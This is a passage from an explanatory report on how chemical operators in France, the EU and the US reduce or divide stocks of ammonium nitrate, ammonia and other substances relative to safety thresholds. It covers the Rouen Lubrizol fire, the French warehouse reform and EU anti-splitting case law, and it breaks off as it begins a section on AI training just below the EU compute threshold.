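Adding the substance to the American lists would close that gap only if the threshold were low enough. If the material at West was sound fertiliser and the senators' figure of 150 tonnes is about right, the amount was less than an eighth of Seveso's lower-tier quantity and also below France's declaration threshold. A French depot holding that amount today would be as free of these storage rules as the Texas one was, even if no one had kept the quantity low to avoid them.

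### Where the fertiliser would go if the rules were stricter

Tighter rules could increase the number of small stores. In 2021 the French inspectorates wanted to tighten control of high-strength fertiliser and relax the rules for the medium-strength kind, which is less likely to explode. *Gestion des risques* warned that if the government tightened control without relaxing the other rules, some cooperatives that had trouble complying would stop storing fertiliser. Stores on farms would then multiply, below the thresholds and with far fewer rules and checks. Other cooperatives would switch to urea, which releases seven times as much ammonia into the air, or to nitrogen solutions, which release four times as much.

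The inspectorates predicted that cooperatives would move their stock out to farms, but they cited none that had already done so. The prediction also supported their case for relaxing one set of rules. French law forbids changes that weaken environmental protection, so they had to argue that the relaxation would be an improvement overall.

The mechanism is still plausible. Farmers spread fertiliser in only a few months of the year, so large stocks have to be stored in between. Suppose a cooperative with 1,000 tonnes closes its store and 25 farmers each take 40 tonnes in advance. The total hasn't changed, and the largest possible explosion is much smaller. But the fertiliser is now in 25 places, some of them next to straw and diesel, and each holds too little to be declared. The cooperative didn't split its stock to deceive a regulator, but the register would look the same if it had.

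Some businesses in the trade instead told the senators that a lower threshold would concentrate fertiliser at fewer, larger sites and so raise the danger around them. Both forecasts could come true if small cooperatives closed and their stock went partly to farms and partly to bigger depots. That split would matter a great deal for safety, but neither side offered measurements of it.

### The plan to lower the threshold to 150 tonnes

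Proposals to lower the French thresholds go back to the accident at Saint-Romain-en-Jarez. Merle told the senators that the government's advisory council on classified installations then recommended thresholds for loose fertiliser of 100 tonnes for a declaration and 500 for an authorisation. In 2021 the inspectorates suggested a declaration threshold of 50 or 100 tonnes for high-strength fertiliser. They also wanted a much lower authorisation threshold for loose high-strength fertiliser, such as 20 tonnes, so that only closely supervised sites would handle it.

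In January 2022 the government opened a consultation on a milder plan, a decree that would set the declaration threshold for high-strength fertiliser at 150 tonnes, whether loose or in bags. This would cut the threshold for bagged fertiliser by 70%.

The draft order that went with it, in the text reproduced by Actu-Environnement, would have taken effect on 1 August 2022. Existing stores would have had six months to set up proper stock records and move combustible materials away, a year to provide fire detection, smoke vents and access for fire engines, and until February 2026 to finish the building work. A store below the threshold avoids the cost of these measures.

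Producers and farmers objected strongly. In *Stockage des engrais* (2022), the fertiliser company Yara predicted that farms would switch to urea and nitrogen solutions, most of them imported. It expected to lose sales equal to the output of its plant at Montoir-de-Bretagne, or 40% of the ammonium nitrate fertiliser it made in France. Yara had an interest in a high estimate. The Breton investigative outlet Splann ! reported in *Ammonitrates sans surveillance* (2022) that the FNSEA, the largest farmers' union, had complained that the government hadn't studied the economic impact. By late July 2022 the government had not adopted either text.

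Merle explained the missing study differently, telling the senators that the ministry had repeatedly asked the industry for data and had received little it could use, apart from a recent claim that the reform would close 40% of sites. That figure leaves out the possibility that a store with 200 tonnes could stay open by cutting its stock to 149.

The objections to lowering the threshold for bagged ammonium nitrate from 500 tonnes to 150 show that a good number of stores held, or expected to hold, an amount in between. But a store with 180 tonnes would have had the same reason to object as one with 499, so the objections aren't evidence that stores clustered just under the old threshold.

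The government then asked inspectors to examine the question again. For *Suites à donner au rapport CGE/CGEDD de 2020*, Pascal, Pillet and André (2023) sent a questionnaire to farm cooperatives and fertiliser merchants. They concluded that ending the sale of loose high-strength fertiliser was possible and necessary, and set out the two scenarios described earlier: a lower declaration threshold or no high-strength fertiliser at all.

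Their section on what operators were likely to do is headed "adaptation rather than compliance", which suggests that many distributors would sooner change what they stored than upgrade their buildings. Adaptation could mean keeping 149 tonnes, but it could equally mean storing a weaker product or no fertiliser at all.

The declaration thresholds were still the same in the June 2026 list from the Direction générale de la prévention des risques, although the last deadline in the 2022 draft had passed by then.

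If France had lowered its threshold to 150 tonnes, stores that had held 200 or 300 tonnes would have had to comply, shrink or close. Within a few years, researchers could have seen which they chose and made a before-and-after comparison like the one for hog farms.

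## Do American chemical sites cut or divide their stock to stay outside safety rules?

American employers who cut their stock to get below a safety threshold are following official advice. In non-binding guidance appended to its Process Safety Management standard (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*), OSHA suggests that small businesses with limited resources could reduce their risk by holding less of a dangerous chemical. Employers of any size may be able to get below the threshold by ordering smaller shipments and keeping only what they need. Where that isn't feasible, OSHA suggests storing the chemical in several locations on the site, so that a release in one won't cause a release in another.

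OSHA's instructions to its inspectors explain when dividing the stock takes it outside the standard. The current directive took effect on 26 January 2024 and replaced one from 1994. Alaska's safety agency adopted it that March, and *Compliance Directive for the Process Safety Management Of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (Keith, 2024) attaches the federal text. OSHA says an employer can be exempt after separating a large stock into smaller lots, but sets a condition: "Segregation requires ensuring that processes are not interconnected or co-located."

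The reasoning is that separated lots can't all escape in one event. Suppose a site has two tanks, each holding 9,000 pounds of ammonia. If they share pipework, or are so close that a fire at one could burst the other, a single accident might release all 18,000 pounds, so OSHA counts them together. If they are unconnected and at opposite ends of a large site, one accident can release at most 9,000 pounds, which is below the 10,000-pound threshold, so the standard applies to neither. OSHA has no set method for deciding how far apart is far enough, so the employer has to work it out from the chemicals, the amounts and the layout.

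The advice has circulated for a long time. SAFTENG's *Is “dispersal of inventory” an accepted method to maintain inventories BELOW PSM/RMP*, a page on a safety consultant's website, describes dispersal as an accepted method and cites the 1994 directive.

OSHA doesn't object either if an employer limits its stock in order to avoid the rules. One example in the directive Keith adopted concerns a warehouse of aerosol cans that use butane and propane as propellants. Each can holds very little gas, but the cans stand together, so OSHA adds them up. The total is sometimes above 10,000 pounds and sometimes below, and if it reaches that threshold at any moment, the warehouse must have the whole safety programme in place. The employer may limit the stock "to avoid being PSM covered", but must be ready to show that the total is always below the threshold.

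An employer that makes this claim falsely may go undetected for a long time. Sites covered by the standard don't have to register with OSHA or notify it, so there is no list from which a site's absence would be noticed.

### Sites that leave the EPA's register

The EPA keeps a register for its Risk Management Program. According to EPA guidance, the owner must deregister a site within six months if its only covered process falls below the threshold, such as after a drop in production.

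Sites leaving the program give their reason on EPA's *Risk Management Program De-registration Form* (2013). It has one box for sites that have reduced their stock of every regulated substance below the threshold, one for sites that no longer use any, one for sites that have closed, and one for any other reason. A plant that cut its stock to avoid the rules would tick the same box as one that cut its stock after losing a customer.

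SAFTENG's *Interesting look at some RMP Data* gives approximate, undated EPA figures for chemicals with more deregistrations than new registrations.

| Chemical | New registrations | Deregistrations | Deregistrations per new registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | 800 | 1,300 | 1.6 |
| Chlorine | 250 | 1,000 | 4 |
| Propane | 100 | 175 | 1.8 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 25 | 175 | 7 |

These figures don't separate the reasons sites deregistered. The imbalance is much larger for chlorine and sulphur dioxide than for ammonia. Chlorine and sulphur dioxide are both used in water treatment, where a works can replace chlorine gas with liquid bleach, so many of these sites may have stopped using the chemical altogether. Stock cuts are a more plausible explanation for ammonia, because a refrigeration plant can redesign its system to hold less ammonia and keep using it. But the 1,300 ammonia deregistrations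 cover all reasons, including closures, so 1,300 is only an upper limit on the number due to stock cuts.

Counting the boxes ticked would separate cuts from closures, but it wouldn't show the motive. The register can't be used to look for a cluster of sites just below 10,000 pounds, because it doesn't include sites below the threshold. At best, it could show a gap just above the threshold. Nobody seems to have published a bunching study of American chemical sites.

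There is better evidence that some people in the trade think about the threshold in advance. EHS Daily Advisor's *Are you close?*, an article for safety managers, describes how to take a process out of the EPA programme by redesigning it to use less of the substance, moving a tank so that a release elsewhere wouldn't affect it, or fitting a smaller tank before the duties begin. If those are too expensive, managers may be able to write an enforceable limit into the site's permit, much as the prefect's order did at Les Ormes. The article shows that the idea is discussed openly, but not how many managers have acted on it.

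### Ammonia refrigeration below 10,000 pounds

The clearest evidence of motive comes from refrigeration. Food factories, cold stores and ice rinks use ammonia because it is cheap and cools efficiently, but it is also toxic. EPA (2020) reported in webinar slides that people can smell ammonia at 5 parts per million and that it is immediately dangerous to life or health at 300. The amount of ammonia in a system, called its charge, ranges from hundreds of pounds to more than 500,000 in the largest food factories, and the federal duties begin at 10,000 pounds.

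A traditional ammonia refrigeration system is assembled on site and sends the ammonia through long pipes to the rooms it cools. Manufacturers now also sell low-charge packages, which arrive with the main parts already connected and need much less ammonia. One manufacturer, Evapco, says the driving force behind these packages is increasing regulation and enforcement, mainly by OSHA and the EPA. It says that staying below a threshold, such as the 10,000 pounds for ammonia, is "now a key objective for many owners and operators".

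Evapco sells the equipment and gains if customers think the rules are burdensome, and it says "many" without giving a number. Still, it is describing what its customers ask for, and it would be unlikely to advertise a way around the threshold if nobody cared about it.

These companies may cut their ammonia to well below 10,000 pounds. The International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration, an industry body, issued safety guidelines in 2005 for systems with between 500 and 10,000 pounds. It later wrote a separate set for low-charge systems because buyers might never have used ammonia before, according to ammonia21's *IIAR seeks feedback on ARM-LC documents*. The later guidelines cover charges of 500 pounds or less, so a company that replaces a 12,000-pound system with a few small packages may end up far below the threshold. A bunching study limited to the band just under 10,000 pounds would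 miss this change, even if the threshold was the only reason for it.

### Holdings under the anti-terrorism programme

The largest official counts of sites that reduced their holdings come from a security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2007 to stop terrorists from releasing dangerous chemicals or stealing them to make weapons. The department listed 322 chemicals and set a screening quantity for each. A site that held a listed chemical at or above this quantity had to fill in an online questionnaire. The department then decided which sites were high-risk, sorted them into four tiers and required each of these sites to write a security plan.

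In July 2012 Spaulding (2012), a senior official in the department, told a House subcommittee in *Statement for the Record* that more than 1,800 sites had completely removed their listed chemicals. More than 900 others had reduced their holdings enough that the department no longer considered them high-risk. Those 900 were roughly one in nine of the more than 7,800 sites that the department had notified since 2008 of an initial high-risk designation.

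Spaulding told the subcommittee that these changes had reduced the number of high-risk sites and enabled facilities "to take actions that minimize their requirements under CFATS". She was describing the avoidance of duties as a success of the programme. Her statement is the department's interpretation of the companies' motives, not a survey of them. She was also arguing against a budget cut, which gave her a reason to credit the programme with every reduction. The period included the recession of 2008 and 2009, when many plants had ordinary reasons to run down their stocks.

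The 900 sites did not necessarily stop just short of a published number. The screening quantity determined only who had to fill in the questionnaire, and the department then assessed the risk itself. The department apparently helped companies anticipate the result. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme by the time it lapsed, included "hypothetical tiering" in its list of what was lost (CISA 2023). This seems to mean telling a site how a change in its holdings would affect its ranking.

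In an account published by HSToday, a security news outlet, the agency described individual facilities entering and leaving the programme as their holdings rose and fell. The number of high-risk sites fell from 4,425 in July 2012 to about 3,200 by 2023, but these totals don't show how much of the fall came from stock cuts.

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023. In principle, this created a good test of whether companies had kept their stocks low to avoid the security duties. If many had, some of them should have let their stocks grow again after the duties lapsed. The removal of Pakistan's tax notches allowed the same kind of test.

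But the government stopped collecting the data at the same moment. In August 2023 CISA warned that its database of chemical holdings was already out of date, leaving emergency responders without current information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked for the older data for its September 2026 report, *Chemical Security*, but CISA no longer kept them in a form the auditors could readily review. CISA also had not assessed how the end of the programme affected security. It is therefore unknown whether any of the 900 sites have since built their stocks back up.

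### When a smaller stock is safer

A large stock can do more damage than a small one. In 1989 an end cap was knocked off a pipe in the refrigeration system of a frozen pizza plant, and up to 45,000 pounds of ammonia escaped, forming a cloud 24 city blocks long. Nearly all of the town's 6,500 residents had to leave, and about 50 went to the hospital, according to an EPA alert. A system with just under 10,000 pounds could release at most 22% of 45,000 pounds.

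But a site that goes below the threshold also no longer has to follow the OSHA standard or the EPA programme's requirements. The OSHA standard requires a team that includes an employee who knows the process to work out what could go wrong, and to review the analysis at least every five years. The employer must also inspect and test tanks, pipes, valves and alarms, correct defects, retrain operators at least every three years and plan for emergencies.

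A rough calculation shows when the smaller stock is worth the loss of these duties. Suppose that an accident releases the whole stock and that the harm is proportional to the amount released. The average yearly harm is then the chance of an accident, p, multiplied by the stock, M. It is the same before and after the cut when

p₂ / p₁ = M₁ / M₂

where 1 stands for before and 2 for after. A site that goes from 12,000 pounds to 9,900 breaks even at a ratio of 1.21. If the loss of the safety programme raises the chance of an accident by more than 21%, the site has become more dangerous on average, even though its worst case is smaller. A site that goes from 45,000 pounds to 9,900 breaks even only if an accident becomes about 4.5 times as likely. A deep cut is therefore much more likely to improve safety than a small trim, yet both free the site from the same duties.

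Dividing the stock reduces harm less than cutting it does. If two separate 9,000-pound tanks replace one of 18,000 pounds, and each is as likely to fail as the single tank was, the worst case halves but the average harm in this calculation stays the same. Any rise in the accident rate from dropping the safety programme then increases the average harm. Division still helps if harm grows faster than the amount released, for instance because a bigger cloud reaches a town that a smaller one would not.

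It is harder to establish how much the duties reduce the chance of an accident. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Storage Facilities* (2017) describes a 2008 accident in which a storage tank nearly 90 years old collapsed, releasing about 2.1 million gallons of liquid fertiliser and seriously injuring two employees. Investigators blamed defective welds that had been inadequately inspected, the sort of failure that maintenance duties are meant to prevent. In 2003, up to 1,920 pounds of chlorine escaped while workers were moving it from a railcar to a trailer, even though the site had carried out a hazard analysis. The analysis had missed the possibility that the gas would overwhelm the equipment meant to absorb it. OSHA chose these cases to encourage compliance, so they aren't a representative sample of accidents.

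A site below the threshold must still comply with the General Duty Clause of federal safety law, which requires every employer to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA's *Ammonia Refrigeration* notes that inspectors can use the clause at sites with less than 10,000 pounds of ammonia, and refers those sites to the industry's own guidelines. A careful company may follow the guidelines and lose little safety. But they are voluntary, and the clause sets no timetable for inspections or training, so a company may let some precautions lapse, as the one at Le Teil did with its fire detectors.

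### More deliveries

OSHA's suggestion of smaller shipments has a drawback for a site that uses up the chemical, because the site then needs more deliveries. A plant that consumes 60,000 pounds a year needs six deliveries of 10,000 pounds or twelve of 5,000. With twelve, workers connect and disconnect hoses twice as often and a truck makes twice as many trips. The plant's worst-case accident would be smaller, but the risk on the road may not fall, since the supplier could serve several customers from the same full tanker.

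Accidents during transfers are a known problem. In addition to the chlorine release, OSHA describes a 1999 case in which someone loaded a shipment into the wrong tank. The chemicals reacted and produced a gas with lethal levels of hydrogen sulphide, which killed the truck driver. In a similar mix-up at a loading dock in 1998, toxic gases injured seven people, and 3,000 workers had to leave or take shelter.

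OSHA doesn't count a tanker's contents toward a site's threshold as long as the driver stays with it and the engine unit remains attached, because transport rules apply until the delivery is over. Under the directive Keith adopted, this is true even when the tanker holds more than the threshold quantity and is connected to a plant that holds less. A site can therefore be officially below the threshold while far more than the threshold quantity stands in its yard, and sites that place smaller, more frequent orders have tankers there more often.

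Refrigeration largely avoids this problem because the system recirculates its ammonia and needs only occasional topping up, so a smaller charge doesn't mean more deliveries. A low-charge package that greatly reduces the total amount of ammonia is probably a real safety improvement, even if the owner chose it to avoid paperwork. The case for a safety improvement is weaker when a plant consumes the chemical every day, especially if it cuts its stock only slightly.

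Accident rates on either side of the threshold would settle much of this, but they can't be calculated from the EPA's data. The Data Liberation Project's *EPA RMP Spreadsheets* (2023), a public copy of the agency's database that volunteers have updated to April 2025, lists the accidents that sites reported in their own filings. Sites that have always been below the threshold don't file, and sites that deregister stop filing, so the database would not show a rise in accidents at a site after it deregistered.

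## What stops a chemical operator from dividing stock to escape the rules?

A company can hold 1,350 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate in Europe without any Seveso duties if it spreads the stock over enough sites. Three sheds with 450 tonnes each would make a single site a lower-tier establishment, because the total exceeds the 1,250-tonne qualifying quantity. If the sheds were in three different towns, none of the sites would be a Seveso establishment.

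The law adds up stock across a whole establishment. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the text of Seveso III, defines this as "the whole location under the control of an operator", as long as at least one installation there contains dangerous substances. An installation is a technical unit such as a warehouse or a production line, together with the pipework, private railway sidings and unloading quays that serve it. Building a second shed, putting a wall across the first or moving the sheds further apart on the same site therefore doesn't change the total.

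In France, splitting the stock between the three towns would also put it under lighter national rules. An operator needs an authorisation to keep 1,350 tonnes of high-strength fertiliser on one site. If the stock is split across three sites, each shed needs only a declaration if the fertiliser is loose, and no declaration if it is all in bags.

### Dividing stock by date, by product or into small heaps

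The amount that counts is the largest quantity present or likely to be present at any one time, so clearing out a shed before an inspector arrives doesn't help. A depot that is nearly empty in December but expects 1,300 tonnes in March is in the lower tier. The directive also covers substances that the operator can reasonably foresee forming in dangerous quantities if a process or store gets out of control.

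An operator can stay below the threshold by spreading deliveries over the season, but this actually reduces the stock it holds at any one time. A depot that buys 1,350 tonnes in three lots of 450, and sells each lot before the next arrives, never holds more than 450 tonnes.

An operator could also try to divide its stock by product, keeping each one just below its own threshold. The addition rule prevents much of this. As the Irish Health and Safety Authority sets it out, the operator divides the quantity of each substance by that substance's threshold and adds up the fractions. The site is in the lower tier if

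q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

where q is the quantity of a substance on the site and Q is its lower-tier qualifying quantity. Take a depot with 900 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate and 100 tonnes of technical grade. The sum is 900/1,250 + 100/350, or 0.72 + 0.29, which is just over 1. The depot is in the lower tier although it has less than three-quarters of one threshold and less than a third of the other. The same sum with the upper-tier quantities gives only 0.22.

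The rule has brought at least one large plant into the upper tier, Lubrizol's factory in Rouen, Normandy, which makes additives for engine oils and other lubricants. According to *L’incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen* (Chevet, Homobono and colleagues, 2020), an official report on a fire there, the plant has been an upper-tier site since 2009 because of the combined total of its substances toxic to aquatic life. The plant hadn't increased its capacity or changed its manufacturing processes.

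However, the operator does the sum three times, once each for health, physical and environmental hazards, and doesn't add the three results together. A store could hold 900 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, which is 72% of its threshold as a physical hazard, and 4 tonnes of a highly toxic powder, which is 80% of its threshold as a health hazard. If the powder has no physical hazards, neither sum reaches 1 and the store has no Seveso duties. This makes some sense, since a poison doesn't make an explosion bigger. But one fire could involve both, and the smoke might carry the poison.

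The operator can leave a substance out of the count if it is present only in quantities of 2% or less of the qualifying quantity and is somewhere it couldn't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. For the lower tier, 2% is 25 tonnes of fertiliser grade, 7 tonnes of technical grade or 200 kg of off-specs material.

The condition on location stops an operator from dividing a large stock into 25-tonne heaps, because one heap could set off the next. The wording arguably allows heaps that really are isolated from each other, but hiding 1,275 tonnes this way would take 51 separate places on one site. The condition also protects only the rest of the site, not the neighbours. Thirty tonnes was enough to kill 19 people at Knurow in 1921.

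### The smaller American units

The American rules count stock over a smaller unit, the process. OSHA's definition, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), covers any activity involving a listed chemical, including storage. Connected tanks count as a single process, as do separate tanks located where the chemical in them could be involved in a potential release. This stops an employer from dividing its stock between neighbouring tanks, but not from dispersing it across a large site, which OSHA openly accepts.

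The EPA defines a process in almost the same words, but it also uses a larger unit, the stationary source. eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) defines this as the buildings, equipment and activities that belong to the same industrial group, are on one or more adjoining properties, and are controlled by the same person or by "persons under common control". This sounds like a Seveso establishment, but it also covers sister companies, which the Seveso definition doesn't mention.

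Under eCFR's *Threshold determination*, a stationary source crosses the threshold only if the amount in a single process exceeds it, so the EPA doesn't add up the stock across the source. The owner still files one risk management plan for all the covered processes at the source, and the source's boundary determines who counts as off site when the owner works out how far a release could reach.

Anhydrous ammonia shows how much the unit matters. A very large site could hold twelve unconnected tanks, far apart, with 4.4 tonnes in each. No tank reaches the American threshold of about 4.5 tonnes, so neither American programme would apply. In Europe the operator would add the tanks together, and the total of 52.8 tonnes would put the site in Seveso's lower tier, which starts at 50. A site with one 40-tonne tank would be covered in the United States but have no Seveso duties in Europe. An operator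 can escape the American rules more easily by dividing a stock, but their lower threshold covers many stocks that are too small for Seveso.

If the American programmes covered ammonium nitrate and used the European threshold of 1,250 tonnes, the company wouldn't have to put its three sheds in three different towns to escape the rules. It could keep all 1,350 tonnes on one site, as long as the sheds were far enough apart.

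### Separate sites, separate owners and parked wagons

The Seveso count includes only stock that is on the site, under the operator's control and not in transit. The table applies these conditions to the same 1,350 tonnes.

| Where the fertiliser is | Largest amount counted together | Seveso status |
|---|---|---|
| Three sheds on one site, one operator | 1,350 t | Lower tier |
| Three sheds on three distant sites, one operator | 450 t | None |
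| Three sheds on adjoining plots, three independent operators | 450 t | None |
| One shed of 450 t, and 900 t in wagons in a public railway yard | 450 t | None |

An operator that already runs a Seveso establishment can't move 900 tonnes to other towns unnoticed, because it must tell the authorities in advance of any significant increase or decrease in its stock. But a company that builds three small sheds from the start has nothing to report. Putting the sheds in different towns does at least limit the worst accident, since they can't explode together.

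Suppose two independent companies each store 700 tonnes in sheds 20 metres apart, on either side of a fence. One fire could set off all 1,400 tonnes. But each company operates only its own plot, and neither plot reaches the 1,250-tonne threshold, so neither counts as an establishment under the rules.

If the two companies are related, the answer is less clear. The operator is whoever operates or controls the site, and national law may also include anyone who has been given decisive economic or managerial power over how the site works. If a company leased a corner of its shed to a sister company, an inspector could therefore argue that one operator still controls the whole building, for example if the same manager orders the stock and the same staff move it. The sister company could reply that it is a separate legal person and runs its own corner. Since the directive has no equivalent of the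 EPA's wording on common control, the outcome would largely depend on the facts and on national law.

Seveso has a separate duty for neighbouring establishments, to address what it calls domino effects. The authorities must identify groups of establishments so close together that an accident could become more likely or more serious. The operators in each group must exchange information and take the overall danger into account in their prevention policies, safety reports and emergency plans, as appropriate.

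Neighbours' stocks still count separately under this duty. Two neighbours with 3,000 tonnes of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate each stay in the lower tier, although their combined 6,000 tonnes is above the upper-tier threshold of 5,000. The duty covers only sites already in one of the tiers, so it doesn't apply to the two 700-tonne sheds. If one of the sheds held 1,300 tonnes, its operator would have to include any available details of the risky neighbour in its notification to the authorities. The neighbour with 700 tonnes would still have no Seveso duties of its own.

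The third gap is goods in transit. The directive excludes transport and "directly related intermediate temporary storage" outside establishments, including at docks, wharves and marshalling yards. At 60 tonnes each, 21 rail wagons can carry 1,260 tonnes. That load counts towards a depot's total if the wagons stand on the depot's private siding, but not if they stand in a public yard across the road.

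The exclusion sets no maximum number of days. An authority could argue that wagons left standing for a month are no longer in "temporary" storage, but it would have to do so case by case. Senator Tabarot raised this problem about a yard in the Rhône department.

The EPA's definition of a stationary source excludes storage that is part of a journey, but includes any tanker or wagon connected to the site's equipment for loading or unloading. OSHA, by contrast, generally excludes a tanker that is making a delivery.

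### The warehouse next to Lubrizol

On 26 September 2019, a fire in Rouen burned about 9,500 tonnes of products at Lubrizol's plant and the warehouse next door. The warehouse belonged to NL Logistique, a subsidiary of the transport company Normandie Logistique. Nobody died or was seriously injured, but the smoke made people ill and dropped soot as far as the Hauts-de-France region.

The case of Lubrizol and NL Logistique looks at first like a stock divided between two operators. Chevet and colleagues found that Lubrizol's finished products made up as much as half the volume in NL Logistique's warehouses. The companies' storage areas were next to each other, and one building stood partly on each site.

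The evidence doesn't suggest that Lubrizol put its products in the neighbouring warehouse to escape Seveso. Its own plant was already in the upper tier and stayed there. Chevet and colleagues trace the business relationship to the sites being next to each other. Lubrizol also had unused permission, granted two months before the fire, to store about 600 more tonnes on its own site. The companies had discussed a sale of all or part of the warehouse site to Lubrizol, which would have put both storage areas under one operator, and so into one establishment.

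The boundary still mattered for safety, because goods moved from Lubrizol to NL Logistique were less well protected. NL Logistique had smoke detectors, but it had no sprinklers, no water reserve for fighting a fire and nobody on site at night. It also had nothing to contain spills, so dangerous liquids and water from the fire hoses ran downhill onto Lubrizol's land. But Lubrizol's upper-tier site also had serious weaknesses, including inadequate fire detection in its outdoor storage area and drains that helped the burning liquid spread.

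NL Logistique was also under lighter supervision than the law required, because its paperwork was out of date and not because it had divided its stock. From 2010, the warehouse's volume should have put it under registration, a French permit that is stricter than a declaration but simpler than an authorisation. The company never told the authorities that its category had changed, so inspectors went on treating it as a site that needed only a declaration.

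The way the rules classified products was also a problem, and counting tonnes better would not have solved it. DREAL Normandie (2020), the regional environmental inspectorate, listed 5,261 tonnes of products that burned on Lubrizol's side. Only 13 tonnes were classed as flammable and 849 as combustible. The other 4,399 counted as non-combustible because they don't give off enough vapour to ignite until they are heated above 93 °C. Once the fire had heated them, they behaved much more like flammable liquids.

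The domino duty is meant for situations like this one, but it failed at Rouen. French rules require a Seveso site's hazard study to cover accidents that spread to or from neighbouring sites, including from sites that Seveso doesn't cover. Lubrizol's study covered neither a fire spreading from the warehouse to the plant nor the reverse. Investigators couldn't tell which side the fire started on, but it must have crossed the boundary.

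Chevet and colleagues doubted that the study would have assessed this risk correctly even if it had included it. The study put the yearly chance of a major fire in one of the outdoor storage areas at 2.3 in 10,000. Chevet and colleagues put it at more than 1 in 1,000, because a small fire nearby could puncture the plastic containers, heat the liquid and then ignite it. The study had treated such linked events as independent. It still had these faults when the fire broke out, although inspectors had visited the plant more than thirty times between 2013 and 2019.

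The domino duty can help only when at least one of the neighbours is a Seveso site and someone does the analysis well. At Rouen, at least one neighbour was a Seveso site, but nobody did the analysis well.

### France starts counting warehouses together

In September 2020, after the fire, the French government changed how it classifies warehouses for combustible goods. Previously, some goods, such as paper, wood and plastics, had their own headings in the national list, so an operator could have several smaller stores under different headings instead of one large warehouse. The classification now covers the warehouse as a whole. The Direction générale de la prévention des risques' *Guide de l’application de l’arrêté ministériel du 11 avril 2017* (2023) says the change is meant to prevent operators from dividing warehouses to get a lighter regime. It calls such division "possible" but gives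 no examples.

The operator first lists every roofed storage building on the site that contains combustible goods. It then groups the buildings that are less than 40 metres apart. Buildings can be linked in a chain, so if A is 30 metres from B and B is 30 metres from C, all three are in one group even if A is 70 metres from C. Fire walls inside a building don't divide it for this purpose.

Next, the operator removes the exempt groups, mainly those that contain no more than 500 tonnes of combustible goods. Groups are also exempt if they are entirely refrigerated or if all their goods come under one other heading. The operator then adds together the remaining groups, even those that are far apart, to find out which permit the site needs.

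Suppose an operator keeps 450 tonnes of furniture in each of three sheds. Under the reformed rules, if the gaps between the sheds are 30 metres, they form one group and the operator must count all 1,350 tonnes. If every gap is 50 metres, they form three separate groups of 450 tonnes, all exempt under this heading. An operator can therefore still divide its stock, but it must leave enough space between the parts. The 40 metres is the minimum distance between warehouses run by different operators, and according to the guide it is enough to limit the effect of a fire in one group on another.

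This approach adds up the large stores across a site, as Seveso does, but lets an operator leave out small ones that a fire is unlikely to reach, as the American process test does.

The reform would not have grouped the two sites at Rouen, where the fire showed how dangerous a boundary between two operators can be. The guide groups warehouses only if the same operator runs them, and it treats any other operator as a third party, even next door. New warehouses must be a minimum distance from third parties, but the buildings at Rouen were old enough to be exempt from the minimum distances in force at the time.

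Following a report on making French logistics more competitive, the government also raised the volume at which a warehouse needs a full authorisation. Some larger warehouses could therefore get a lighter permit without dividing, even though the reform made it harder to get one by dividing. The reform came with stricter safety requirements for new and existing warehouses, so a lighter permit doesn't necessarily mean weaker protection. France Chimie, the industry association, estimated that the rules introduced after the fire would affect 2,300 warehouses, as well as 2,500 sites that need an authorisation or come under Seveso, according to a French Sénat summary.

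### Splitting a project to avoid an environmental assessment

Another part of EU law has an explicit rule against splitting. Authorities must assess a project's environmental effects before approving it if those effects are likely to be significant. Member states may use size thresholds to decide which projects need an assessment, which gives developers a reason to divide a large project into small ones. The EU Court of Justice has repeatedly held that neither developers nor authorities can avoid an assessment this way.

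In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court considered Irish rules that required an assessment for peat extraction only at 50 hectares or more. Ireland had assessed no peat projects, although machines had made small-scale extraction far more intensive and valuable bogs were disappearing. The Court ruled that Ireland could not use a threshold that ignored the combined effect of several projects. *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA* (2008) concerned the rebuilding of Madrid's ring road as a series of separate works. The Court said that splitting a project could not defeat the purpose of the law.

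The purpose that matters is the law's, so the authorities have to look at the combined effects and don't have to prove that anyone meant to escape the rules. In *Umweltanwalt von Kärnten* (2009), a planned power line between Italy and Austria was well over the 15-kilometre threshold, but only about 7 kilometres of it were in Austria. The Court held that Austria had to consider the length of the whole line, even though nobody had divided it to avoid an assessment and the border just happened to cross its route.

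Chemical stores are among the projects that may need an assessment, so this case law could apply to a depot that a company builds in stages. But it would lead only to an assessment before construction, not to a Seveso prevention policy or regular Seveso inspections.

The Seveso definitions depend on the place, the operator's control and the quantity, regardless of the operator's purpose. A depot that reaches 1,250 tonnes by mistake is therefore in the lower tier, while one that stops at 1,249 tonnes to avoid the duties is not.

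EU law has a general ban on abusing its rules, which might fill part of the gap. The Court set out the test in *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a case about a German company that collected subsidies for exporting starch products to Switzerland and then brought them straight back. The authorities must show that a company met the formal conditions of a rule without achieving the rule's purpose, and that it created those conditions artificially to gain an advantage. The leased corner of a shed might fit that description. But the doctrine developed mainly in subsidy and tax cases, and using it to impose safety duties on a chemical store would extend it considerably.

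A test of combined effects and a test of purpose would also catch different operators. A test of combined effects would catch the two independent companies with 700 tonnes on either side of a fence, because one explosion could involve both sheds. A ban on deliberate splitting, like the one on structuring bank deposits, would miss them if they had never thought about the threshold. Only a test of purpose could catch the company with sheds in three towns, because its sheds can't explode together, and the company would have a good defence if it had customers in all three towns.

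## Does an AI developer gain by training just below a compute threshold?

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 trillion tokens takes about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Training it on 23 trillion tokens takes about 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. By leaving out about 4% of the training, the developer would avoid the presumption of systemic risk and the duties that come with it.

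A developer that wants to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut its training run by just over 80% to avoid the same duties. Either developer gains only if the duties would cost it more than the lost training was worth.

### What the duties cost

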